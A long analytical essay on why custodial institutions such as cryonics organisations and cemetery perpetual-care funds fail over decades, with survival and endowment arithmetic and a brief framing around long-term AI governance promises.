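# Why long-term custodial institutions fail, and what that implies for century-scale AI safety promises

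## What a custodial promise is and how it can fail

A custodial institution is an organisation that has promised to look after something on behalf of others for decades or longer. Cemeteries are the most familiar kind. A family buys a plot, and the company that owns the ground promises to maintain it long after the family has died out or moved away. Seed banks hold crop varieties for future farmers. Cryonics companies keep dead bodies at very low temperatures in the hope that later medicine can revive them, and government agencies guard radioactive waste that will stay dangerous for longer than any government has lasted.

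Custodial promises have three features. Somebody hands over money or trust now. Most of the service comes later, often after everyone who made the agreement has died. And the beneficiary, meaning the person, group or thing the promise is meant to serve, can neither check the work nor switch to another provider. A pension fund also takes money now and pays out decades later, but pensioners notice when a payment fails to arrive, and they can sue. A body in a steel tank, a seed or somebody who will be born in 2150 can't notice a failure or sue over it.

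An ordinary firm that does bad work loses customers, and the loss is a warning as well as a punishment. A custodian paid upfront can skimp on its work for thirty years without losing any income.

Companies and governments have recently made similar promises about artificial intelligence. Some depend on a body meant to hold a company to its stated mission. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) groups both companies with the brewer Carlsberg and the watchmaker Rolex, as businesses controlled by a foundation or charitable trust. Other promises are to preserve retired models by keeping the stored numbers an engineer would need to run them again. Governments have promised, alone and through international bodies, to oversee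 the technology. The intended beneficiaries are the public, including people not yet born, and perhaps the models themselves, if they have interests. None of these beneficiaries is in a good position to inspect the work.

### Why people turn to nonprofits, and what the form leaves open

Many custodians are nonprofits, and a standard explanation comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann. He argued in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) that people turn to nonprofits when they cannot check what they are buying, a situation he called contract failure. In *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (1981), he illustrated this with the relief charity CARE. Suppose a donor pays ten dollars to send a hundred pounds of dried milk to hungry children in Africa. The donor will never meet the children, so the owners of a profit-seeking firm could send less milk, or none, and keep the difference. A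 nonprofit may also earn a surplus, but it may not distribute it to the people who control the organization. This rule, which Hansmann named the nondistribution constraint, leaves those people with less to gain from cheating. He made the same argument about nursing homes, where patients are often too ill to judge their own care.

A custodial promise combines the two cases and adds a long delay. One person pays for a service that someone else receives and can't assess. So if Hansmann is right, the nonprofit form should help most here.

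But the constraint only weakens one motive for bad work. It doesn't supply money or competence, or make anyone check the tank. The law lets a nonprofit pay its managers reasonable salaries, and a manager who can't keep the money saved by neglect can still benefit from working shorter hours. Hwang and Lund point out that a nonprofit also has no shareholders, who would normally elect the directors, inspect the books and complain about waste. The board often chooses its own successors.

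*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, takes the criticism much further. Its central point is that Hansmann made the wrong comparison. He compared what nonprofit and for-profit managers gain from cheating, but each manager chooses between cheating and honest work, and bad work is less effort for both. The article also argues that the nonprofit form doesn't work as a signal of quality, since a dishonest provider can adopt it at least as cheaply as an honest one. *Associative Governance Structure*, by Enjolras, reports a milder view from several economists, that the nondistribution constraint does not guarantee trustworthiness.

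The 2026 article probably goes too far, because it treats managers as people who want only income and leisure. Hwang and Lund argue that a sincere purpose can partly replace shareholders by giving managers a goal, motivating staff, and giving outsiders a standard to enforce. They also cite a study of hospitals in which 0.9% of for-profits closed each year, against about 0.2% of nonprofits. That gap is large, but closure rates don't measure how well hospitals treat people. Hospitals also have patients, relatives and doctors in them every day who can hold them to their purpose. A custodian whose beneficiaries can't speak up has far fewer outsiders to do this, so some of the nonprofit advantage may not carry over.

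### Five ways to fail

Digital archivists have had to think about custodial failure in unusual detail because their collections decay quickly and nobody looks at most of the files. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, the computer scientists Baker, Shah and colleagues list threats to data that must last for decades, including bankruptcy and changes of mission as well as disk crashes. Most of these threats apply equally to the long-term care of graves and seeds.

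A custodian can run out of money. Baker and colleagues call economic faults the biggest threat to digital preservation. They observe that many organisations declare success once a collection is online, without planning for the power, cooling, staff and replacement equipment it will need every year. They advise planners to expect budgets to rise and fall, possibly to zero.

An institution can also stay solvent but stop doing its job, as its activities gradually move away from the duty it was founded to meet. This is called mission drift, and it is harder to spot than bankruptcy because the institution keeps its name and building and still publishes an annual report.

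A custodial promise can also fail at succession, when one set of responsible people hands the duty to the next. Baker and colleagues describe a large IT company that closed a research laboratory, copied its projects to tape and sent the tapes to another of its laboratories. Few people there knew the tapes existed, and nobody documented them. When researchers later wanted some of the data, the company still had the tapes, but no one could tell what was on which tape, and there was too much to index again. Long Now, an American foundation that promotes long-term thinking, describes generational change as one of the most critical moments for any organisation that hopes to last, and adds that projects without a supporting institution often fade away within a generation.

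Outside shocks are the most obvious danger. The *2020 NDSA Agenda for Digital Stewardship*, a research agenda for digital archives, lists changes in the law, catastrophic weather, war and economic downturns among the things that can destroy an archive, along with internal causes such as curators' errors and a change of leadership.

Last, a fault can go unnoticed until it is past repair. Manufacturers said CD-ROMs would last for decades, sometimes 75 to 100 years, but many lasted two to five. Baker and colleagues calculated how much it helps to check for damage. They took a disk that fails outright about once in 160 years on average, and assumed that silent damage is five times as frequent, about once in 32 years. With two copies and no checks, the chance of losing the data within 50 years was 79%. The average time to loss was also 32 years, so the second copy added almost no protection, because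 once one copy was silently damaged, the data would be lost if the other failed at any time before someone noticed. Checking the disks three times a year cut the chance of loss to 0.8%.

In a custodial institution, someone other than the beneficiary has to do this checking, and they need a reason to keep doing it.

### The chance of lasting a century

The annual failure rate, *h*, is the chance that an institution stops meeting its duty in a given year through any of the five kinds of failure. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*, and if the rate stays constant, the chance of getting through *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*.

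| Annual failure rate | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |

A custodian with a 1% chance of failing each year has about a 10% chance of failing within a decade, but will more likely than not fail within a century. To have a 90% chance of lasting the century, it needs an annual failure rate of about one in a thousand.

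An institution can't show that it has such a rate by pointing to a short clean record. With a 2% annual failure rate, it has an 82% chance of getting through its first ten years without failing, and with a 0.1% rate, a 99% chance, so ten good years barely distinguish the two. These figures also assume a constant rate, whereas real risk probably bunches around particular moments, such as the founders' retirement or the first deep recession, and a young institution may not have faced any of them yet.

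The natural remedy is to use more than one custodian. If three custodians each have a 37% chance of lasting the century, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 25%, so the chance that at least one survives is about 75%. With ten such custodians, it is about 99%.

That result depends heavily on the custodians failing independently. Suppose that half of each custodian's 1% annual risk comes from causes that would end all of them together, such as a war, a change in the law or the collapse of a currency. Each custodian still has a 37% chance of lasting a hundred years, but the chance that at least one of the three survives drops from 75% to 57%. Adding more custodians can never raise it above 61%, which is the chance that no shared disaster happens in that time.

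Shared causes of failure are also easy to miss in advance. Baker and colleagues describe a New York data centre that the September 11 attacks destroyed. Its backup across a river took over as planned, but chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching the backup site, and eventually it could not keep running unattended. When they assumed that one fault makes a second ten times as likely, the chance of loss in their well-checked pair of disks rose from 0.8% to 7.8%, and they warned that the true link could be orders of magnitude stronger. They recommend copies that differ in location, management and the organisation behind them, which would rule out, for example, three cemeteries that keep their money in the same bank.

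### What it costs to pay for a duty for ever

An endowment is money invested so that its returns pay for a duty indefinitely. Let *C* be the cost of the duty in the first year, *r* the yearly return after inflation, and *g* the yearly growth of the cost after inflation. A bill of *C* that falls due in a year's time takes *C*/(1 + *r*) today. The bill after that is larger by a factor of 1 + *g* but has one more year of returns to help pay it, and so on without end. As long as *r* is greater than *g*, the terms shrink and the whole series adds up to

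principal = *C* / (*r* − *g*).

The table shows the result for a duty that costs $1,000 in its first year, with a return of 4%. The last column shows what happens if the founders assume the cost will never grow and so set aside $25,000.

| Real growth of the cost | Sum needed | How long $25,000 pays in full |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $25,000 | for ever |
| 1% | $33,333 | 47 years |
| 2% | $50,000 | 35 years |
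| 4% | no sum suffices | 26 years |

In the bottom row, costs grow as fast as the money does. Each future year then uses up the same $962 of today's fund, so no finite fund can pay for every year forever. This case is plausible because guarding, mowing and monitoring are mostly labour, and wages tend to rise faster than prices when a country gets richer.

The loss in the 1% row is more insidious because it can go unnoticed, like the faults that ruin disks. After ten years the underfunded endowment still holds about $24,500 in real terms, a loss of 2%, which any trustee would attribute to ordinary market noise.

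The usual rule for trustees is to spend only what the fund earns above inflation. Alliance magazine traces this rule to the economist James Tobin, who in 1974 called trustees "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present". The rule preserves the fund's general purchasing power, but that is not enough if the cost of the fund's particular duty rises faster than prices overall.

The assumed return of 4% may also be too high. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, put the real return from 1900 to 2025 at 6.6% a year for American shares, 1.6% for bonds and 0.5% for Treasury bills, so an even mix of shares and bonds would have earned roughly 4%. But America was lucky, and other countries' shares have generally done worse. Dybvig (1998), in *Using Asset Allocation to Protect Spending*, cites figures for 1921 to 1996 in which American shares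 returned 4.3% a year after inflation, while the average across the countries studied was 0.8%. UBS's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2025* (2025) gives 3.5% a year for shares worldwide so far this century. At 3.5%, the $50,000 in the table rises to $66,667.

Even a correct estimate of the average return would not make the fund safe, because the formula assumes the return is steady. Dybvig gives the example of a fund that earns 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 30%, while inflation runs at 3% and the trustees spend 4.5%. After inflation and spending, the fund gains 2.5% a year on average, but in the long run its real value almost surely dwindles to nothing. This happens because gains and losses multiply, so a fund that rises 30% and then falls 30% has 91 cents left of each dollar. The average stays high because of a few extremely lucky outcomes that any one institution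 is unlikely to get, and Dybvig compares the fund's distant value to a lottery ticket.

No fund can guarantee perpetual annual spending above its value times the riskless rate of interest. If that rate is 0.5%, which is what Treasury bills have historically earned after inflation, a constant real cost of $1,000 a year requires $200,000, eight times the amount needed at 4%. If the real cost grows by even 1% a year, no sum invested at 0.5% is enough.

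## Cryonics: the early thaws and the organisations that followed

Since 1966, cryonics organisations have been freezing the dead in the hope of later revival, and most of the early organisations failed within about fifteen years. A member of the movement recorded who thawed, where and when, so we know unusually well what went wrong.

The procedure begins after legal death. As The Wire describes it, a team packs the body in ice, washes out the blood and replaces it with chemicals similar to antifreeze, which limit the growth of ice crystals. The team then cools the body to −196°C in liquid nitrogen. Nobody has ever revived a person stored this way. About 28% of the American physicians in a May 2026 survey, reported in Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* (2026), thought some form of revival was at least somewhat plausible. Whether or not they are right, the custodian has to keep the body cold until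 somebody can attempt revival.

The storage vessel, called a dewar, is a giant thermos flask with a vacuum between its walls. It needs no electricity, but a little heat always leaks in and boils off some of the nitrogen, so somebody has to keep topping it up. If the vacuum fails, the nitrogen boils away much faster. KrioRus, a Russian company, stores up to ten people head down in one vessel so that their brains would stay cold longest if the level fell, as its chief executive explains in ForkLog's *Inside Russia's cryonics industry* (2026). The daily work is cheap and dull, but a thaw, unlike an overgrown lawn, can't be put right later, so a few bad weeks can waste decades of care.

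### Relatives who paid by instalment

Most of what follows comes from Perry (1992), a history last updated in 2014. R. Michael Perry talked to most of the people involved and thought his dates were right to within a year or two. I trust his dates more than his judgments, because he was hardly neutral. He worked for the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, now one of the two leading American cryonics organisations, from 1987 until his death in April 2026, and Alcor stores his brain.

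Three organisations handled the early cases. Cryo-Care, in Phoenix, belonged to Ed Hope, a wigmaker whose interest in freezing people was mainly financial. Its first patient, in April 1966, was a woman who had already spent two months embalmed in a mortuary refrigerator, and her relatives had her thawed and buried within a year. After about two years Hope saw that he wouldn't make a profit and passed his remaining patients to relatives or other organisations. Curtis Henderson ran the Cryonics Society of New York, and Robert Nelson, a television repairman, ran the Cryonics Society of California. Both societies were nonprofits but froze and stored patients through for-profit sister companies. Their nonprofit form made no visible difference, although Hansmann expected it to help buyers who can't check quality.

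Relatives usually paid for storage as they went along, and in New York they also had to supply the capsule. They stopped for ordinary reasons. Andrew Mihok's family refused to pay after two weeks. Paul Hurst's son moved to Australia and no longer wanted to pay. Clara Dostal's two children kept her on dry ice for nearly two years before the cost and the emotional strain became too much.

Herman Greenberg's daughter Beverly was in her teens when he died. She had his newly buried body dug up with a backhoe so that the New York society could freeze it. She became the society's vice president and lived frugally on odd jobs. In November 1973 she died while sleeping in her truck in the society's unheated building, a few feet from his capsule, possibly of hypothermia. None of her living relatives wanted to pay, and her father was reburied.

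Perry thinks the New York society looked after its patients reasonably well. When a family stopped paying, the society handed over the body, usually to a relative, before anyone thawed it. This was a sensible way to avoid lawsuits, but it didn't help the patient.

Families who did keep paying looked for lower prices. Louis Nisco was moved from Cryo-Care to Nelson because Nelson charged the least for storage. Steven Mandell's mother moved him from New York to Nelson for the same reason. Nelson also persuaded a New York policeman, Nicholas DeBlasio, that he could store his wife Ann more cheaply in a vault of his own. All three patients thawed. Relatives could compare fees but had no easy way to tell how well each vacuum seal would be maintained.

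### Chatsworth

By March 1969 Nelson had three bodies on dry ice at a mortuary owned by Joseph Klockgether, who wanted them gone. Nisco's capsule was also there. Nelson and Klockgether had it cut open, took Nisco out, removed an internal support and spent most of a night fitting all four bodies inside. A welder needed several more hours to seal it. The bodies must have warmed considerably, though Klockgether maintained that they stayed frozen. He kept the capsule filled with nitrogen for another 14 months, and the frequent deliveries made his mortuary conspicuous.

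In May 1970 Nelson lowered the capsule into an underground vault he had bought at a cemetery in Chatsworth, a suburb of Los Angeles. The relatives had stopped sending money. Nelson later said in a court document that he maintained the capsule for another year and a half anyway, and Perry infers that Nelson quietly let the four bodies thaw by about the end of 1971.

Nelson kept accepting patients. When Mandell's capsule arrived from New York, he added Mildred Harris and an eight-year-old girl, Genevieve de la Poterie, whom he had frozen in January 1972. If Perry's dates are right, the first four had already thawed by then. The vacuum in this second capsule needed frequent pumping and evidently didn't get enough attention. Around mid-1974 somebody found that the capsule had been without nitrogen for "a long interval". Nelson testified that he refilled and maintained it for several more years,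 although the three people inside had already thawed.

A third capsule held a six-year-old boy, frozen in October 1974, and Pedro Ledesma, whom Nelson froze in 1976, about ten months after Ledesma died. The boy's father took over the maintenance and dealt directly with the nitrogen supplier. The capsule was still working when Nelson's operation ended in April 1979, and the boy's body was in good condition. This is a single case, but it fits the argument about checking, because the capsule that survived was the one a parent looked after.

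Nelson thawed the boy and Ledesma that month, which brought the number of people thawed at Chatsworth to nine. The local press then found the vault in ruins, more than seven years after the first four people thawed. Nelson told a reporter, "It didn't work. It failed. There was no money."

Dostal's children had already begun a lawsuit. They had spent more than $2,000 on dry ice while waiting for Nelson to take their mother, which he never did. Relatives of some of the Chatsworth patients joined the suit. After a five-week trial, the court found Nelson liable for fraud, and both Nelson and Klockgether liable for intentionally inflicting emotional distress. The awards came to nearly $1 million. The magazine Cryonics reported that two of Harris's children were each awarded about $213,000 against Nelson and $200,000 against Klockgether, about $826,000 in total. Klockgether's insurer paid $400,000.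 Nelson had no insurance and little money, and he negotiated to pay only about $18,000 in lawyers' fees.

The law responded years too late to save anyone, and it compensated the relatives for their own distress. It also had little power over a custodian with no assets. Some cryonicists called Nelson a liar and even a mass murderer, while others saw a man trying to run a storage site with almost no money. Both views have some merit. The lack of funding made failure very likely, but secrecy made it worse, because families who knew what happened to the first capsule could have kept their relatives out of the second.

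### The New Jersey vault

DeBlasio's vault, in a cemetery in Butler, New Jersey, failed even though he never gave up on it. He began storing his wife's body there in August 1971 and tended the site himself. The body of a woman from California was placed in the same capsule the following year.

The capsule's uninsulated steel filling pipes carried heat inside, which boiled off more nitrogen and iced up the lid. The capsule had no gauge for the nitrogen level or the temperature, so the only way to inspect the inside was to force the lid open. DeBlasio filled it every seven weeks, by which time it was nearly empty. If the nitrogen began to boil off a little faster, the capsule would run dry before the next visit.

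In August 1978 somebody broke the ice on the lid with a hammer or another heavy object, causing a leak in the vacuum jacket. A friend helped repair it, but similar trouble followed, and around May 1979 the bodies partly thawed and decomposed. DeBlasio and his helpers had to thaw them completely to get them out, then repaired the capsule and put them back. It failed again, and in July 1980 they gave up and buried both women. Mike Darwin, a cryonicist who helped remove the bodies, blamed the loss on "lack of sense" rather than lack of money.

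### Sixteen failures out of seventeen

Perry counted seventeen documented freezings through 1973, and all but one ended in failure. His case histories allow a rough sorting by cause.

| How storage ended | People |
|---|---|
| Relatives gave up, stopped paying or had the body buried | 7 |
| First Chatsworth capsule, abandoned after payments stopped | 4 |
| Second Chatsworth capsule, which ran dry unnoticed | 3 |
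| New Jersey vault, with poor equipment and handling | 2 |
| Still in storage | 1 |

Eleven of the sixteen failures followed a family's withdrawal or a halt in payments, and five followed neglected or badly designed equipment. The failures were not independent, because Nelson's methods played a part in nine of them, seven in his own vault and two in the vault he helped DeBlasio set up. Of the sixteen, Ann DeBlasio was preserved longest, for about ten years.

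James Bedford, whom Nelson's group froze on 12 January 1967, is the survivor. Perry attributes his escape from the later thaws to his relatives, who took him away promptly. Cryo-Care stored him for a time, and his son then kept him in several places before handing him over to Alcor some two decades after the freezing. According to Cryonics (1991), Alcor moved him out of the capsule he had occupied for 18 years on 25 May 1991. His son could notice a failing custodian and move him to another, which Bedford couldn't do for himself. Just as importantly, the son handed him to an organisation that could keep him after the son's death. Beverly Greenberg was probably as devoted, but she died before she could arrange anything similar.

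Perry's main lesson is that only people who have arranged to be frozen themselves should do the daily work of maintaining frozen patients or pay for it. The relatives in most of the failed cases had made no such arrangements. Perry argues that people with a personal stake fight harder, even for patients they hardly knew, and judge better when to save money by keeping only the head. He reports that doing so saved several patients whose funding had run out, and that none of the failures involved a head-only patient.

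The reasoning is attractive. A custodian who expects to become a patient has a reason to want a tradition of good care, because she'll depend on the next generation of custodians to follow it. The nondistribution constraint can't give her that motive.

But the evidence for it is thin. Bedford's devoted son saved him, but Perry doesn't claim that the son had signed up. DeBlasio cared enough to keep going for years, but his vault failed because he lacked a gauge and a sound lid. The later organisations that had committed members also collected their money in advance, so their better record can't show which change mattered more. I think money mattered more, since so many of the sixteen cases ended with an unpaid bill. The head-only comparison is weak for a similar reason, because head-only storage belongs mostly to the later, better-funded period. It does show the value of a cheaper fallback,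 since a custodian who can halve the cost of a duty without abandoning its core has an option besides giving up.

### Payment in advance

Modern cryonics organisations no longer wait for relatives to pay. Alcor requires the full sum within a few days of legal death, and most members arrange this through a life insurance policy that names Alcor as beneficiary. Best explains that money from a bequest would arrive too late, because a court has to process the estate first.

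Alcor's *Required Costs and Cryopreservation Funding Minimums* lists the 2022 price of storing a whole body as $200,000, of which $60,000 paid for the procedure, $25,000 went to a fund for the emergency team, and $115,000 went into long-term care. Storing only the head cost $80,000. The whole-body minimum has since risen to $220,000, according to *A Mathematical Model of Alcor’s Economic Survival*. By the endowment formula, $115,000 earning 4% after inflation would pay for $4,600 of care a year, as long as the cost of care rose no faster than inflation.

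Prepayment has its own weakness, because members often sign up decades before they die and prices rise in the meantime. Alcor charged $60,000 for a whole body in 1981, so a member who bought that much insurance that year and died in 2022 would have covered only 30% of the 2022 price. Alcor's *50th Anniversary Business Model* (2022) concedes that the model "does not protect against rising costs". For years Alcor let older members keep their original terms and absorbed the shortfall. Alcor's *Cryopreservation Funding and Inflation* describes partial remedies, including a 1980s rule that diverted 10% of gross revenue to patient care, but admits that nobody had ever quantified the problem. The losses stayed manageable because few underfunded members had died.

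### Alcor's Patient Care Trust

By late 1991 Alcor's fund for patient care held almost $1 million and was by far the organisation's largest asset. According to Alcor's history of the fund, the board worried that anyone who sued Alcor for any reason could go after the money, and that Alcor itself might be tempted to spend it in a bad year. The board decided to move the fund into a separate trust, but the move took almost eight years. One difficulty was that a trust needs a beneficiary and the patients, being legally dead, could not be one, so Alcor became the legal beneficiary on their behalf.

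Alcor's board approved the trust in May 1997 and made it irrevocable in May 1999. The trust agreement, Alcor (1997), turns Perry's lesson into a legal requirement. All five trustees must have arranged for Alcor to preserve them, and at least three must have a relative, partner or similar companion already in storage. Trustees can't be employees or officers of Alcor, and they are paid only their expenses. Only one trustee can sit on Alcor's board. Trustees serve staggered five-year terms. Alcor's board needs a unanimous vote to remove one early and can remove no more than two in any twelve months.

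Alcor looks after the patients and submits its expenses to the trustees, who can refuse any item, with arbitration if the two sides disagree. The trustees can spend money on revival research only when the year's investment income exceeds the cost of care by at least 30%, and then only from the income above that margin.

In 2016 Alcor created a second trust to hold most of the investments, partly because its lawyers thought the first was still too exposed to lawsuits. Over $12 million moved into the new trust in March 2018. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Alcor Care Tr Supporting Organization 06062016* show total assets of $17.4 million at the end of 2022 and $23.0 million at the end of 2023, with $17.5 million of liabilities in 2023. The liabilities first appeared in 2020, along with an $11.2 million expense. Total assets rose that year, so the cause was probably a change in bookkeeping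 rather than spending.

At the end of 2021, Alcor had 189 patients and the second trust held $19.1 million, or about $101,000 per patient. A 4% real return on that money would pay for roughly $4,000 of care per patient per year, while the 0.5% that Treasury bills have historically earned would pay for about $500. These figures are averages across whole bodies and heads, which cost different amounts to keep, and they leave out the first trust's property and cash.

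This arrangement is much more secure than billing a grieving son every month, but it still depends on Alcor. Alcor's board elects the trustees of the first trust, and Alcor directors must hold three of the five seats on the second. Alcor is both the beneficiary entitled to enforce the first trust and the contractor that trust pays. If Alcor and the trustees both failed in their duties, the patients would have no separate legal representative. The relatives on the board are the nearest substitute, and they will be available only as long as new patients keep arriving.

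Money set aside for storage can't keep the rest of the organisation running either. ProPublica's *Alcor Life Extension Foundation Inc* lists revenue of $4.02 million and expenses of $4.92 million for 2024. In a newsletter quoted in February 2026 in Fight Aging!'s *A Reinvigorated Alcor and Growth in Cryonics*, Alcor calls its care trust "very healthy" but acknowledges that the operating side has struggled to keep pace. Alcor had just received one of its largest gifts and wants to build a similar endowment for operations. Until it does, the organisation that the trust pays could fail even if the trust has plenty of money.

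### The Cryonics Institute and the later record

The Cryonics Institute, in Michigan, is Alcor's main American counterpart and charges much less, at $28,000 for a whole body. More, a former president of Alcor, objects that this price applies only to lifetime members and excludes transport, funeral homes and the emergency team. Even if all $28,000 went into a storage fund, a 4% return would yield only $1,120 a year, about a quarter of what Alcor's $115,000 would yield. The Institute may well have lower costs, but it has less room for error on each patient.

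The two organisations also choose their leaders differently. Alcor's directors pick their own successors, while the Institute's members elect theirs. More (2026), in *Building Biostasis Organizations to Last*, sees risks in both. A board that picks its own successors can preserve its purpose, but nobody can vote it out if it governs badly. Outsiders could take over an elected board, especially at the Institute, where only 15% of members vote. The Institute limits voting to members who have arranged their own preservation and who either hold lifetime membership or have belonged for at least three years. More suggests a mixed board, with perhaps four directors chosen by the board and three elected by members. He also points out that most of a cryonics organisation's members will eventually be in storage and unable to vote.

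The number of living members per patient at Alcor has begun to fall, from about seven in 2021 to about six in November 2025, when *Frozen* (Attkisson, 2025) reported 1,500 members and more than 250 patients. Perry's system relies on custodians with a personal stake, so it needs a steady supply of living people who expect to become patients.

Failures have become rare since the 1970s. Perry put the number since then at five or six, including Samuel Berkowitz, whose relatives lost interest or ran short of money in 1983 and turned down an offer to keep his head for free. Alcor gave up one patient in 1994 under a court order because her will said she did not want to be frozen. The American Cryonics Society, founded in 1969, has moved most of its patients to the Cryonics Institute, which shows that a backstop (a second body that takes over a duty) can work in this field.

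Alcor is now 54 years old and the Institute turned 50 in September 2026, so together they have operated for 104 years without either collapsing. If each had faced a 1% chance of failing every year, there would still have been a 35% chance of both surviving this long, and at that rate most custodians would not last a century. The calculation also makes cryonics organisations look more reliable than they have been, because it leaves out Cryo-Care and the New York and California societies. Much of the record is also very recent, since roughly a quarter of Alcor's patients arrived after 2021. The trust has existed for less than thirty years and has never had to cope with Alcor's failure.

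### KrioRus

The most serious recent breakdown happened in Russia and began with a quarrel between people who both wanted to keep the patients. Eight enthusiasts founded KrioRus in 2006 because they wanted to be frozen one day and found the American services too expensive. The company signed 100-year contracts. Its best-known founders, Danila Medvedev and Valeria Udalova (also known as Valeria Pride), were a couple and later separated.

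In November 2019 Udalova registered a company, Open Cryonics, with herself as sole proprietor, and Medvedev responded with several lawsuits, according to Futurism's *Frozen 3*. On 7 September 2021, after reportedly planning for three months, she went to the storage building that Medvedev controlled, had a section of the wall cut out, and loaded the vessels onto a truck. Police stopped the truck a short distance away. Jewish World Review's *New World Order* (2021), summarising a report in Slate, states that the move caused damage and spilled liquid nitrogen, and that the bodies were returned to Medvedev's building while police investigated who controlled all 81 bodies. The pair were still fighting in April 2022, according to O'Neill's *They Were Russia’s Cryonics Power Couple* (2022).

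KrioRus fits Perry's lesson poorly. Its founders had exactly the stake he recommended, and nobody was trying to abandon a patient to save money. A stake gives custodians a reason to care for the bodies, but it also gives them a reason to seize the bodies when they distrust each other. The company lacked a way to settle who had custody that both founders would accept.

In March 2026 Udalova told ForkLog that KrioRus had 106 people in storage and that she was now its sole owner, so conflicts between owners were "entirely excluded". The published interview doesn't cover what became of the vessels in Medvedev's building. Udalova was also building a fund of property, shares and cryptocurrency, and planned eventually to turn the company into a trust that would protect it after her death. The company's contracts are meant to last a century, but for now they depend on her completing that plan before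 she dies.

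## Cemeteries: perpetual care funds that fell short

Cemeteries were collecting money in advance for permanent care long before cryonics began. Kansas required its private cemeteries to do so in 1901 (Stalter 2019, *Cemetery Trust*). Cemeteries are a better test of prepayment than cryonics because there are far more of them and dozens have few plots left to sell. California has also reviewed the accounts of its private cemeteries and found that only 21 of 180 had large enough care funds.

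### How the money is supposed to work

A perpetual care fund is a trust that receives part of the price of every grave a cemetery sells. Trustees invest the money, the cemetery spends the income on mowing, watering and repairs, and nobody may spend the principal. The actuary Hayden Burrus had spoken to more than 40 regulators and legislators in the United States and Canada when he wrote *How to Put Aside Enough Now To Cover Cemetery Costs Later* (2001). Most places required cemeteries to deposit 10% to 20% of each sale, and he found none that let them withdraw principal.

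The promise can be weaker than the word "perpetual" suggests. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1507. Trust funds* (2024), a cemetery that sells perpetual care for a plot has to provide only as much care as the income from the buyer's payment covers. If the payment was too small, the family has bought permanently inadequate upkeep.

In California, the legal minimum deposit for a grave fell well short of the estimated cost of maintaining it. In 2017 the state's Cemetery and Funeral Bureau, which licenses private cemeteries, reported that the minimum was $4.50 per square foot, or $117 for a standard grave of 26 square feet. At a 4% return, that deposit earns $4.68 a year, about 41% of the $11.34 a year that the bureau estimated each space would cost to maintain once its cemetery had sold out. By the endowment formula, covering the full cost required a deposit of $283.50 at a 4% real return,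 or $378 if the cost grew 1% a year faster than general prices.

| Law passed in | Minimum deposit per grave | Yearly income at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | $6.50 | $0.26 |
| 1969 | $26.00 | $1.04 |
| 1992 | $58.50 | $2.34 |
| 2008 | $117.00 | $4.68 |
| 2021 (final step in 2024) | $250.00 | $10.00 |

Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 8738* gives the current rule as $250 or 10% of the price after discounts, whichever is greater, up to $10,000. The $250 floor still yields less than the $11.34 cost, which is in 2016 prices. The bureau had recommended raising the floor every year with consumer prices, but legislators left it fixed, so 3% inflation would halve its value in 24 years. The 10% share does rise with prices, so the problem is mainly with graves that cost less than $2,500.

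Old graves are a much bigger funding problem than cheap ones. If a cemetery deposited $6.50 for a grave in 1939, that deposit would have had to grow by about 5% a year for 77 years, on top of any income the cemetery withdrew, for a 4% yield to cover the cost of maintaining the grave in 2016.

### Why the trouble comes late

A cemetery with plots to sell can pay its gardeners out of sales, so nobody needs to ask whether the care fund's income would be enough alone. Stalter describes Kansas operators who set aside enough land to last into the next century and forecast their revenue by the decade. Throughout that time, the grass can look perfect while the fund is far too small. When the last plots are sold, probably years after the death of whoever decided how much to deposit, sales revenue and new deposits end together, but the grounds still need care.

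Reinvesting the income could have fixed much of this, even with deposits at the legal minimum. A $117 deposit left to grow for 30 years at a 4% real return would have reached about $380 in today's money, and would then have yielded $15 a year. Most California cemeteries, old and new, instead spent all their income every year. The bureau suggests saving more of it but concedes that some cemeteries couldn't afford to maintain their grounds if they did.

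Mowing is also easier to budget for than occasional large repairs. Burrus points out that roads need repaving and buildings need new roofs, perhaps once every 20 years. At a 4% real return, a cemetery would need about $42,000 today to pay for a $50,000 restoration every 20 years forever. A fund sized to cover the gardeners' wages won't have that extra money.

The buyers of some graves paid nothing towards a fund. California made funds compulsory only for cemeteries that opened on or after 7 September 1955, and 142 of the 195 that the bureau licensed in 2017 were older. All but four of those had set up funds voluntarily, but some had sold many graves before doing so. Burrus calls this kind of exemption unfair because it makes later buyers pay for the whole cemetery. The burden is heaviest where the cemetery is nearly full and few buyers remain to share it.

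### How many funds are big enough

The bureau left out 15 cemeteries, mostly because they had no fund, served a single family or had failed to file their reports. It sorted the other 180 into three groups.

| State of the fund at the end of 2016 | Cemeteries | Share | Fund growth needed per plot still to be sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income covers the spaces already sold | 21 | 12% | Minimal |
| Income falls short | 117 | 65% | $431 |
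| Income falls short and catching up looks harder | 42 | 23% | $2,876 |

Together the funds held $1.2 billion and earned $41.3 million in 2016. Caring for the 8.3 million spaces already sold would cost an estimated $94.0 million a year in the long run. The bureau estimated that the funds needed another $1.13 billion in capital to cover those spaces.

The bureau's estimate of the gap is probably too low. It assumed a yield of 4.66%, the average over five years, but income in 2016 was only 3.4% of the funds' value. At that yield, the gap is about $1.5 billion. The bureau also assumed that maintenance would cost 20% less after a cemetery sold out, because the operator would employ fewer people and might let standards drop to the legal minimum. Families who bought plots when the grounds were well kept may not have expected lower standards later.

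An underfunded cemetery hasn't failed yet, and many of the 159 can keep paying their gardeners from sales for decades. The urgent cases are those with too little money and few plots left. In 2024 the bureau counted 43 of these among 192 licensed cemeteries, or 22%, according to *SB 1312* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Local Government's analysis of a bill on abandoned cemeteries. The two counts use different definitions, but they don't suggest that the weakest group has shrunk since 2017.

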